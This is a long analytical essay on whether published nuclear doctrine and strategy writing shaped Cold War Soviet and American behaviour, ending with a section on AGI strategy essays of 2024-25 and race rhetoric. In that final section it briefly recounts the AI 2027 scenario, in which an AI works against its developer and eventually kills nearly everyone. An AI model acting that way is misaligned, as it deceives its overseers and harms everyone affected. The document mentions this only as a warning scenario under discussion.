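The war plans were changing in the same direction. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes declassified histories of the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the joint American plan for nuclear war. The first version, SIOP-62, listed 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. Its 16 options differed in how long the forces had to prepare, from an immediate launch of the bombers and missiles on alert to a launch of everything after 28 hours. SIOP-63, which took effect in the summer of the speech, allowed as many as 4,000 courses of action and let a president hold back attacks on cities.

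McNamara did not mention that the plan also had a pre-emptive option, which allowed a first strike if the United States received unequivocal warning that a Soviet or Chinese attack was about to begin.

Soviet leaders rejected the proposal within weeks. Khrushchev and Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, a former chief of the General Staff, argued that many military bases were so close to cities that nobody could destroy the bases and spare the cities. They also took the speech as a sign that Washington was considering a first strike. That was a reasonable inference, because an attack on missile sites works best before the missiles are launched. Soviet writers often accused the West of trying to "legalize" nuclear war by making rules for it, according to Wolfe's *Soviet Influences on an Arms Control Environment* (1964).

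Moscow also had reason to refuse because in 1962 it had far fewer long-range weapons than the United States, so a war confined to military targets would have favoured the Americans. Schelling later wrote that the weaker side can deter best by seeming capable only of an all-out response, but if war comes anyway, it will wish it had taken limits seriously. The Soviet rejection may therefore have been declaratory policy too, so it is weak evidence of what Soviet commanders would have done.

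McNamara soon dropped the theme. By the mid-1960s he was stressing "assured destruction", the American half of MAD, partly because it gave him a fixed standard for refusing requests for more weapons. But according to Burr and Savranskaya, SIOP-63 continued to shape the war plans until the mid-1970s, so what American officials said in public had changed much more than what their forces would do.

### Sokolovsky's *Military Strategy*

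Soviet authors also had foreign readers. In 1962 a group of officers under Sokolovsky published *Military Strategy*, the fullest public account of Soviet military thinking in decades, and two American translations appeared the next year. Schelling described what followed in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026). American officials, scholars, journalists and even students studied the book closely. In their second edition, the Soviet authors answered some Western commentary and corrected what they regarded as misconceptions. They also quietly changed some of their own text, and Schelling saw signs that they had softened the more extreme claims, as if they feared that the West might take them too seriously.

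He drew two lessons for anyone who wants to influence an adversary. The first was to "speak seriously to some serious audience and let him overhear". The second was to listen, because people choose their words more carefully when they know someone is paying attention.

An enemy has reason to believe a message it overhears if a lie would also mislead the people the message was written for. Officers who write a textbook for other officers want them to learn from it, so they cannot fill it with things they don't believe. A government can lie in a statement addressed to the enemy without misleading its own officers. Schelling compared statements issued at the disarmament talks in Geneva to menthol cigarettes, which smokers could recognize by their green packets. He supposed that Soviet leaders had learned to recognize such statements just as easily.

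However, this advantage weakens once authors know the enemy is reading. The second edition of *Military Strategy* was partly a message to Americans, so they had less reason to treat it as candid. Its softer wording does not prove that Soviet war plans had become milder. The exchange did show each side that the other was reading, which is necessary for a text to create common knowledge.

Khrushchev gained much less from his boasts about missiles. Halpern (1964), in *The Soviet Strategic Interest in Limited Disarmament*, a study for the CIA, describes how he used the first successful Soviet test of an intercontinental missile, in 1957, to claim that American superiority was over and to demand concessions. Halpern found that Soviet leaders made aggressive declarations but acted cautiously, because they knew they were still the weaker side. The claims won no settlement over Berlin, but they helped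 persuade Americans that they were falling behind. Schelling thought this belief had improved American bomber and missile forces and enlarged some of them. In 1961 the United States widened its lead and announced that it was well ahead. The boasts were close to self-defeating, because belief in a Soviet lead helped the United States increase its own.

### What former Soviet officials remembered

The best evidence of how Soviet officials received American doctrine comes from interviews that BDM, a Pentagon contractor, conducted during the Soviet collapse and in the years just after. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) compares the interviews with what American analysts had believed at the time. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a doctoral thesis using the same interviews, includes 40 records from 22 Soviet officers, officials and analysts,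 along with seven from Americans. Thirteen of the 40 come from two men, General Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff and the military analyst Vitalii Tsygichko.

The interviewees agreed that Soviet leaders dreaded nuclear war. A 1968 Defence Ministry study found that the Soviet Union could not win one even if it struck first. In a 1972 exercise, officers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industry. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when he had to push a button and asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. The official ideology was still that the country would survive and win, but by these accounts nobody in the leadership believed it.

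Nearly all the interviewees also said they had inferred from American weapons that the United States was preparing to strike first. Satellite photographs showed American missile silos close together and poorly protected, which made sense to Soviet commanders only if the missiles were meant to be launched before an attack arrived. For years the Soviet military wanted to be able to pre-empt such a strike, and according to Burr and Savranskaya, pre-emption remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Washington had not decided on war, but its plans did allow for a first strike, because American planners feared that Moscow was preparing one.

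The interviewees were recalling events up to three decades old, and retired officers have an interest in describing their own plans as defensive. Brezhnev and most of the other top leaders of the period had died before the interviews. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded by its claim that the arms industry, rather than the military, decided how many missiles to build. None of the findings that Burr and Savranskaya list links a Soviet decision to a particular American speech, so the interviews are better evidence of what Soviet planners believed than of where they got their beliefs.

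### Schlesinger's limited options, 1974

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, so a massive American response to a small attack would have been suicidal. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, told journalists in Washington on 10 January 1974 that the United States was changing its targeting to give the president smaller options. President Nixon signed the secret directive a week later. Schlesinger wanted both Moscow and the European allies to believe that the United States would respond to a limited attack. The new war plan did not take effect until 1976, so for two years the United States had announced a policy that its war plan did not yet reflect.

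Soviet commentators replied that no nuclear war would stay limited. In the interviews, former officials described a doctrine of "all against any", meaning a massive response to any nuclear use. Privately, officers had considered responding proportionately to a limited strike, though they doubted a war could stay limited for long.

Schlesinger told the BDM interviewers that this scepticism had helped. Because the Soviets believed that a limited American strike would lead to all-out war, he said, the limited options would deter them. Suppose Moscow would gain 60 from a small attack in Europe and lose 1,000 in an all-out war. If the United States has only a massive response, and Moscow puts the chance of its use at 5%, the expected loss is 50 and the attack looks worthwhile. Now suppose the United States instead has a limited response that would inflict a loss of 100, with a 40% chance of being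 used. If Moscow expects the limits to hold, the expected loss is 40 and the attack still looks worthwhile. If it thinks half of such strikes would grow into all-out war, the expected loss is 0.4 × (0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100), or 220, and it will not attack.

On this reasoning, the announcement deterred best if Moscow believed that Washington might fire but did not believe that the war would stay small. The description of a controlled war did not have to be self-fulfilling to deter. But Schlesinger was speaking long afterwards and may have made the policy sound more calculated than it was. Moscow's disbelief would also have been disastrous if deterrence had failed, because an American president might have ordered a small strike expecting a small reply.

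### Presidential Directive 59, 1980

President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 on 25 July 1980. It was secret, but newspapers reported it within two weeks, and on 20 August Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the policy in a speech at the Naval War College. He called it the "countervailing strategy" and presented it as a refinement of existing policy. He said the United States did not think it could win a nuclear war, but it had to make sure that Soviet leaders could not think they could win one either. It would therefore be able to attack what they valued most, including their armed forces, their command posts and the industries that supported a war. A revised war plan followed in 1983.

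The argument assumed that some Soviet leaders might believe they could win a nuclear war. The historian Richard Pipes had argued in the late 1970s that they did. If the interviews are right, the directive was meant to correct a belief that Soviet leaders no longer held, or had never held. The General Staff concluded in 1981 that any use of nuclear weapons would be catastrophic, but the 1968 study had already reached much the same conclusion. Several American officials, including Robert Komer, the Pentagon's head of policy when Carter signed the directive, told the interviewers that they too had thought Moscow saw nuclear war as unwinnable.

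The Soviet press called the directive a preparation for nuclear war. The directive could easily strengthen the fear of a first strike, because weapons accurate enough to destroy command posts in retaliation could also destroy them in a surprise attack. Brown's assurances could do little to ease that fear, since a government planning a first strike would have offered the same ones. This does not settle whether public talk of fighting a nuclear war increased the danger in the years that followed.

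### Did Americans teach Moscow deterrence?

Some Americans believed that their writing had gradually taught Soviet leaders about deterrence, and the dates are consistent with this. Wolfe, writing in October 1964, found nothing in Soviet literature like the Western work that treated deterrence, military forces and arms control as parts of one problem. By the late 1960s, according to the interviews, the Soviet leadership had accepted that nuclear forces served to deter. In 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which restricted missile defences and is the usual example of successful teaching.

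Other specialists thought that Soviet planners had kept their own doctrine throughout. Hines quotes both opinions at the start of his thesis. Raymond Garthoff held that deterrence was a crucial element of Soviet policy from 1963. John Dziak thought it was a matter for diplomats and propagandists, while military strategists focused on fighting wars. Nathan Leites suggested that Soviet leaders understood the difference between deterring a war and fighting one so well that they kept quiet about it. In his view, they would threaten the largest possible strike before a war but might show restraint once it began. The officers' private interest in proportionate responses fits Leites's suggestion, though it does not prove that the silence was deliberate.

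The interviews support parts of each view. Soviet officials did come to rely on deterrence, but Hines calls their idea of it very simple. They wanted American leaders never to believe they could attack without terrible consequences, or feel safe enough to do as they liked in Europe. McNamara also wanted each side to accept the other's ability to retaliate as a source of stability. The interviewees did not see the balance as stable even when the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles, and they went on seeking superiority. The Soviet Union also kept building the heavy land-based missiles that Washington called destabilizing, because they were cheaper and its geography made submarines harder to deploy.

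Soviet officials also did not need an American text to learn that nuclear war would ruin them. They had their own weapons tests and studies, and by the late 1960s they had enough missiles to retaliate. Soviet authors did borrow from American theory when they wrote for foreigners. Wolfe cites a January 1964 article by a Soviet scientist, Yuri Sheinin, in the American *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which used the vocabulary of Western arms control but rejected its conclusions. In MacKenzie's terms, this shows only generic performativity, meaning that the theory was used.

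Hines concluded that the growth of Soviet nuclear forces was "relatively unresponsive" to American actions and policy statements. He attributed this mainly to the power of the arms industry, the point Marshall had doubts about. If he is right, even a perfectly clear American speech would have had little effect on how many missiles the Soviet Union built. It might still have affected how Soviet leaders behaved in a crisis, but the interviews contain no clear example of this.

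Published doctrine therefore seems to have given Washington less influence over Moscow than its authors hoped. Soviet officials found the threat of retaliation credible largely because they could see the forces behind it. The public statements did let American officials explain their budgets and answer their allies' doubts, which would have been a reason to publish even if nobody in Moscow had been reading.

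### Declaratory policy and ambiguity in 2026

The last formal Nuclear Posture Review, in 2022, said the "fundamental role" of American nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack. The United States would consider using them only in "extreme circumstances" to defend its own vital interests or those of its allies and partners. It would not use them against countries that have no nuclear weapons and comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The review did not define "extreme circumstances" or rule out using nuclear weapons first.

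This vagueness is deliberate. The Biden administration considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first and declaring that their only purpose was to deter or answer a nuclear attack. It rejected both policies because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do comparable damage. Several allies had also feared that such a promise would leave them exposed to a conventional invasion. A precise red line also shows an adversary how much it can do without crossing it.

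A government may also say clearly what it will not defend and then change its mind. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defensive perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea. Halpern thought Moscow had probably expected the United States to stay out of a Korean war, because the administration had indicated that it would. But President Truman reversed course when the North invaded that June.

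Ambiguity can also hide a bluff. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Secretary of State James Baker deliberately gave Iraq the impression that it might face nuclear retaliation if it used chemical weapons, although President Bush had already decided against this. Iraq did not use them, though it may have held back for other reasons. The gap between declaratory and action policy could be useful only while Iraq did not know about it. Baker later described the bluff publicly, which gave future adversaries a reason to doubt similar hints.

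Since March 2026 the Pentagon has been reviewing its nuclear strategy again. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, who leads Strategic Command, previewed the results on 5 August, saying the review would recommend more limited nuclear options but no change to declaratory policy. In Nitze's terms, action policy is changing while declaratory policy is not. Colby repeated that the Pentagon was increasing the president's options in written testimony published in Klippenstein's *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026). The International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026) described the review as still under way on 2 October.

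Colby also told the August audience that since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, neither can "absolutely dominate". China has asked American governments to acknowledge that each country is vulnerable to the other, and they have traditionally refused. Colby spoke at a conference near Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska, and the Pentagon published the transcript, so Chinese officials could overhear him, much as Schelling recommended. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) suggests that the new approach could help avoid a race in long-range weapons, but might also make the United States rely more on threats to use nuclear weapons first in a regional war.

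In May, five veterans of earlier reviews warned the Pentagon not to assume that Russian and Chinese leaders see the world as Americans do, and urged it to explain any change of strategy clearly to potential enemies as well as to allies and the public. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Journal of Policy & Strategy* (2026) reprinted their advice. In August, Colby and Correll gave little indication of whether the additional weapons would be meant to start a nuclear exchange or only to respond to one.

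## Did public theories of fighting a nuclear war make one more likely?

War-fighting doctrine is the view that a nuclear war could be fought in a controlled way, and perhaps won. From 1960, some civilian strategists argued for it publicly in books and magazines. Their critics feared that describing such a war as survivable would make it more likely. The strategists replied that war might come anyway, and that a country without a plan for it would be easier to threaten and would suffer more.

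### Kahn and his critics

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. In *Closed System*, Shuttleworth summarized Kahn's main thesis as the claim that extensive civil defence could keep a nuclear war from causing total devastation. One of Kahn's tables ran from 2 million American dead and a year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. He thought the differences were worth planning for. Shuttleworth accepted the thesis but joked that a nuclear war would also cause few casualties if everyone first moved to the moon. The damage would depend on how much protection was feasible.

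The mathematician James Newman reviewed Kahn's book in *Scientific American* in 1961. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963) quotes him calling it "a moral tract on mass murder". The article also notes that the physicist Ralph Lapp read Kahn and classed him as a supporter of disarmament. Newman's view of Kahn proved more popular, and a few years later The New York Review of Books compared Kahn's public image to Dr. Strangelove, the mad strategist of Stanley Kubrick's film.

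Kahn offered *Scientific American* a reply, but its editor answered that he saw little point in thinking about the unthinkable. Kahn took the title of his next book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), from that answer. He wrote in it that nuclear war might seem immoral, insane or unlikely, "but it is not impossible", a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews. He also argued that leaders should not assume both sides would fire everything at once, because they would then have no plan for stopping a smaller war.

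Kahn was right that ignoring a danger does not remove it. But his reply is a better argument for studying nuclear war than for publishing the results, because officials could have studied it in secret without alarming Moscow or making the idea more familiar. His best reason for publishing was that he had to persuade the public to pay for shelters, which would be expensive.

### *Victory Is Possible*

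Twenty years later, the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne made a similar case in *Victory Is Possible*, published in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. Many officials in Washington believed that nobody could survive a nuclear war, and Gray and Payne complained that this belief was "rapidly becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy for the United States". They meant that a government convinced that defence was useless would not build any, leaving its people as vulnerable as it had assumed.

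They wanted the United States to plan to defeat the Soviet Union with losses that "would not prohibit U.S. recovery" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?*). They estimated that attacks on Soviet weapons, combined with defences at home, could keep American deaths to about 20 million. They also wrote that no president could credibly threaten a war expected to kill 100 million Americans.

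On those figures, their policy could have saved lives even if it had made war more likely. If there was a 2% chance, without defences, of a war that would kill 100 million Americans, the expected loss would be 2 million. If defences cut the deaths to 20 million, the expected loss would be lower as long as the chance of war stayed below 10%. This calculation leaves out deaths in other countries and depends on the estimate of 20 million. Beres (1983), in *Victory Is Not Possible*, replied that talk of victory ignored the medical evidence about death, injury and disease after a nuclear war. He also doubted that plans for fighting a nuclear war would deter Moscow any better than the existing strategy.

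Payne, Gray's friend and co-author, later defended him against the charge of wanting to fight a nuclear war. In *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Payne, 2020), he wrote that Gray's aim was always to prevent war and that one article had received its provocative title without Gray's knowledge. But Gray's argument does not depend on Gray's motives. If an American president had a plan that did not amount to suicide, Soviet leaders would have more reason to believe that the president might respond to an attack, and also more reason to fear that the president might strike first.

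The journalist Robert Scheer collected statements by politicians and officials who seemed to share the strategists' view. Truthdig's *Classic Scheer Interviews From ‘Playing President’* reprints a January 1980 conversation with George H. W. Bush, then a presidential candidate. Bush said a country could win a nuclear exchange if its leadership, industry and a percentage of its citizens survived, and it did more damage than it suffered. He added that Soviet planning rested on the same "ugly concept".

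T. K. Jones, a senior Pentagon official under President Reagan, told Scheer that people could survive in a hole covered with a door and three feet of earth. With enough shovels, he said, "everybody's going to make it." Jones later said that his remarks had been misinterpreted, but Scheer had recorded the interview, according to Truthdig's *Thomas K. Jones, Arms Negotiator Who Made the Derided ‘Enough Shovels’ Remark*. In August 1982, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that any defense secretary who was "planning not to prevail" in a nuclear war deserved impeachment.

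A reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1982) thought Scheer was too interested in shocking his readers. Scheer's quotations show that some people in or near power talked as the strategists did, but none of these men said he wanted a war. Such talk could still have raised the risk by changing American war plans, frightening Soviet leaders or weakening moral objections to nuclear weapons.

### War plans

American planners were preparing to fight a nuclear war long before Gray and Payne wrote *Victory Is Possible*. McNamara and Schlesinger had already given presidents more limited options. Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 the same summer the article appeared, so it almost certainly didn't inspire the directive. Payne claims only that policy had by then moved closer to positions Gray had taken earlier. RAND's analysts had a more obvious influence, through McNamara, but mostly by way of classified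 studies and briefings.

The government also paid for some of the theory. The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency sponsored Gray's *Nuclear Strategy and National Style* (1981) under a contract that began in February 1980. Officials may fund a strategist because they already agree with him, which makes it hard to tell who influenced whom.

The political theorist S. M. Amadae thinks the influence came from game theory itself, which is more basic than any one book. In *Deterrence* (Amadae, 2015), she argues that game theory favoured war-fighting over MAD. As she describes it, game theory assumes that people choose whatever will have the best consequences for them from that moment on. If Soviet missiles had already destroyed American cities, killing millions of Soviet civilians would not bring anyone back. A president who reasoned this way would not retaliate, and an enemy who knew this would not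 be deterred. A threat to fight on in order to come out ahead seems to avoid the problem, because carrying it out would serve a purpose.

Amadae adds that Schelling weakened his own defence of MAD by treating the nuclear standoff as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, as in the race where racing alone was worth 5. Superiority at every level of fighting then seems to be the only protection, but she thinks superiority over another nuclear superpower is impossible to maintain.

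Amadae's argument explains why many strategists found MAD unsatisfying. But a game theorist does not have to use the Prisoner's Dilemma. If racing alone is worth only 3, restraint by both sides can last, and Amadae herself writes that the two arsenals and the arms agreement of 1972 had removed any trace of the dilemma. Schelling also answered the problem of pointless retaliation by arguing that a government can threaten to let a crisis get out of control. That threat can frighten an enemy even if no sane leader would deliberately order the final attack.

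The history does not fully support Amadae's argument either. She acknowledges in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* (2018) that RAND's staff had become disenchanted with game theory by the 1960s. Gray drew on history and culture, and according to Payne he rejected the idea that all leaders reason alike. Amadae attributes Carter's change of policy mainly to Schlesinger's doctrine. The political scientist Brian Auten, whom she disputes, thinks it changed because Carter's advisers learned more about Soviet power. Neither explanation requires anyone in the White House to have studied game theory.

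The case that public theorists changed the plans is therefore weak, and it is even harder to show that the plans made war more likely. A president who could order a small strike might be more willing to use nuclear weapons than one who could order only a massive strike. But no president has ordered a limited nuclear strike, so nobody knows how strong the temptation would be.

### The war scare of 1983

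In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2025) show that NATO had changed its procedures and message formats since earlier exercises, and that this time the script took its forces from normal readiness to general alert. They also show that Soviet air forces in Central Europe went on unusually high alert in response, and that Leonard Perroots, the general in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed this and advised against raising the American alert level.

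The main dispute is whether Soviet leaders thought an attack was coming. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the exercise might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes the board's evidence, which included more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, helicopters carried nuclear weapons to military units, and nearly all other flights stopped from 4 to 10 November, perhaps to keep aircraft ready for combat. The board inferred that Soviet commanders might have seriously suspected that the exercise was cover for a real attack. A 1984 American intelligence estimate had found no genuine Soviet fear of imminent war.

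In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles rejects the idea that war was close. He traces most accounts of a near-war to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Gordievsky said the alarm came from RYaN, a Soviet project for detecting preparations for a surprise attack, but Miles found that RYaN was still at an early stage of development. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence services treated Able Archer as routine in their reports, and an East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo discussed mostly domestic business when it met on 15 and 24 November. The Soviet alert also ended on 9 November. By Miles's account, the exercise's script moved to nuclear use that day, making it the worst time to relax if anyone feared a disguised attack.

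Miles has the better evidence about what Communist governments were thinking, because the board did not interview Soviet officials. But the KGB's archives remain largely closed, and some of his witnesses were recalling events more than twenty years later. In February 1984 a Soviet colonel wrote in the General Staff's journal that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack. General Danilevich, one of the main witnesses in the BDM interviews, remembered great tension in 1983 but said there had never been a "war scare". Most of this evidence is consistent with some commanders being really worried while the Politburo showed little sign of it.

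In 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages of evidence about the exercise, including Perroots's warning, from its published history of the period. The National Security Archive has republished them.

However serious Soviet fear was, the evidence suggests that it came mainly from weapons and events. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which a Soviet commander called a "cocked pistol" at Moscow's temple. A CIA study concluded that these missiles gave Moscow another reason to strike first if it expected NATO to use nuclear weapons. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, and the United States had invaded Grenada in October. Soviet leaders also noticed what Americans said, and Yuri Andropov, then the Soviet leader, resented Reagan's speeches. But in July 1981, when he still headed the KGB, he told an East German colleague that the United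 States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

Talk of winning a nuclear war may have made the missiles look more threatening by suggesting a reason to use them first. This is plausible but mostly guesswork, since Soviet planners would have worried about the missiles even if they had never heard of Gray or Kahn.

Soviet texts had a clearer effect on Americans. In August 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* reported that Soviet military manuals stressed winning a war. Bush cited Soviet planning when he defended the idea that a nuclear war could have a winner, and Pipes relied on Soviet military writing for his argument. The doctrine that Soviet officers published helped persuade Americans to prepare for a kind of war that Soviet leaders dreaded.

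### The backlash

Public talk of nuclear war also helped the people who opposed it. The freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In November 1982, voters supported a freeze in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot. The movement's founding appeal came out a few months before *Victory Is Possible*, and its supporters had other reasons for alarm, such as Reagan's military build-up. But remarks like Jones's helped campaigners, and Scheer took the title of his book *With Enough Shovels* from that one.

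Reagan never accepted a freeze, but he changed his language. In a radio address on 17 April 1982, he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and told those protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. After the war scare, he became more interested in what Soviet leaders feared. In a remark published by the National Security Archive, he concluded, "Maybe they are scared of us," and he wanted to discuss it with them face to face.

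In Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Each leader had now said publicly, in front of the other, what both governments had long believed in private. The leaders of the five nuclear states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated the sentence in January 2022.

If the war-fighting theorists hoped to make Americans comfortable with the idea of victory, their writing was partly self-defeating. Crediting them with the Geneva statement would overstate their influence, because Reagan had his own horror of nuclear weapons and Gorbachev wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race. The statement left in place the war plans and their options for limited strikes.

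### Moral limits

A theory might also make war more likely by making nuclear weapons seem more acceptable. Carol Cohn's *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) described how this could happen among specialists. In 1984 she attended a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy with other college teachers and then spent a year observing strategists at a university centre. They spoke of "clean bombs" and called dead civilians "collateral damage". Cohn found that as she learned this language she became less afraid, but also less able to express her objections. The language's nearest equivalent to "peace" was "strategic stability", which referred to the balance of weapons.

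Cohn's account is persuasive about how professional language can change the way someone thinks and feels. But she was a single observer, and she did not test whether people who spoke this way were more willing to use nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly found evidence against such a link in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), a study of American war games from the Cold War. The players, including officials and military officers, were generally very reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in a simulation.

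Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral prohibition on using nuclear weapons developed after 1945, partly because of antinuclear campaigns. In her view, it helped restrain American leaders in Vietnam and the Gulf War, where the enemy could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. According to the record of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles agreed that the "tabu" would somehow "have to be destroyed". If they could not destroy it, a magazine article was unlikely to. Leaders also had practical reasons for restraint, such as the fear that other countries would follow their example.

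Survey experiments suggest that the American public's objections are weaker than Tannenwald's account implies. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, gave a representative sample of American adults a fictional news story about a terrorist group building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria. In the story, the United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, about half preferred the nuclear strike, and roughly three-quarters said they would approve if the president ordered one.

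In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked another representative sample of Americans to choose between two ways of ending a war with Iran. Continuing an invasion would kill 20,000 more American soldiers, while dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city would force Iran to surrender. About 56% preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48% when it would kill 2 million. In another version, the alternative to the invasion was conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 67% preferred it. Some people therefore objected to the nuclear weapon itself, but fewer than we would expect if the taboo were strong.

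Later studies confirmed part of this and qualified the rest. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found that Americans were not unusual in giving weight to military advantage. But people's answers evidently depend a good deal on what they have just read. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Carpenter and Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment and found less support for the bombing when they prompted people to think about law or ethics. Koch and Wells found in *Still Taboo?* (2021) that vivid details of what a nuclear attack does to its victims also reduced support.

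These experiments give the critics of war-fighting theory some support. Kahn, Gray and Payne wrote mainly about effectiveness, survival and recovery, the considerations that made nuclear use more acceptable to respondents. But the respondents had to accept the military estimates in the story as facts, whereas readers of a strategist can doubt his figures or read his opponents. None of the experiments tested the effect of reading a strategist, and the respondents are not the people who would order a strike.

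Polls about Hiroshima suggest that public theories of nuclear victory did little to weaken the wider public's moral objections to using nuclear weapons. In August 1945, 85% of Americans told Gallup they approved of the atomic bombings of Japan. In 2015, 56% told the Pew Research Center the bombings had been justified. The questions were worded differently, and because they concerned a past war, they do not measure willingness to fight a new one. Still, if the theories did weaken moral objections, other influences outweighed that effect.

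## What were the AGI strategy essays of 2024 and 2025 trying to bring about?

Four texts did much to shape the public argument about AGI and national power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently lost his job as a safety researcher at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* that October. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put AGI at the top of its yearly list of recommendations. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how the next few years might go.

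| Text | What would happen | What to do about it | What publication was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | AGI by about 2027, then a government project and a race with China | Secure the laboratories and build a clear American lead | Alerting officials to what a few hundred insiders already expected |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Decades of scientific progress in five to ten years, if all goes well | A coalition of democracies should get ahead and stay ahead | Giving people something to hope for as well as to fear |
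| The Commission's report | China might reach AGI first | Congress should fund a programme like the Manhattan Project | Getting Congress to act |
| *AI 2027* | AI automates AI research in 2027, and a race with China leads to disaster or a narrow escape | No recommendation in the story itself | Starting a debate about how to avoid the disaster |

The AGI strategy essays of 2024 and 2025 were meant mostly to change minds in Washington and in the AI industry, whereas American officials had written their nuclear doctrine partly for Moscow. Anyone in Beijing could read the essays too.

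### Forecasts with a purpose

Aschenbrenner wrote that his main claim about a government project to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) was descriptive. He thought the national security agencies would not leave the work to a start-up, whether or not people liked the idea. But he also argued that the United States had to win the race to superintelligence. The forecast served that aim, because an official who believes that a government project is coming anyway has a reason to start planning one.

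He thought an early arms control treaty with China would be unstable, because either side could break out of it and be far ahead within months. He therefore wanted the United States to first build a lead that China could not hope to close, and then offer to share the peaceful benefits of AI if China gave up the race. He proposed the offer partly because a losing China might otherwise try to sabotage the American effort. The MAIM proposal later relied on this same threat of sabotage.

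Amodei's coalition would work in much the same way. It would secure its supply of chips, restrict its adversaries' access to them and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing.

Both plans depend on what the adversary believes. A government that thinks it has already lost may take the offer, but one that thinks it can still take the lead has strong reason to speed up. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both published while the race was still undecided, and both told their readers how much the winner would gain.

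In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors described an AI race in the hope of preventing its worst outcome, though they said they were aiming for an accurate prediction and were not recommending anything. In their story, an American company discovers signs that its most advanced AI is working against it. In one ending, the company presses on because a Chinese rival is close behind, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer system. If the first ending had frightened readers into acting differently, *AI 2027* would have been what Merton called a suicidal prophecy.

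At least one important reader took a different lesson from the paper. In May 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States would pause if AI were getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The characters reason in roughly the same way in the ending meant as a warning. Vance may well have held this view before he read the paper, but his answer shows how a warning about a race can leave a reader more worried about losing it.

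The Commission offered much less argument than the other authors. It asked Congress to let the executive branch sign long-term contracts with AI companies and data centres, and asked the Defense Department to treat AI as one of its highest priorities for supplies. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that the report contained little evidence of this.

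### Does talk of a race start one?

Two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had already warned about such language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separated the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking about one. In a real race, developers might neglect safety, and the winner might gain too much power. But they thought talk of a race could make governments less willing to cooperate and more willing to cut corners, even if nobody was racing yet.

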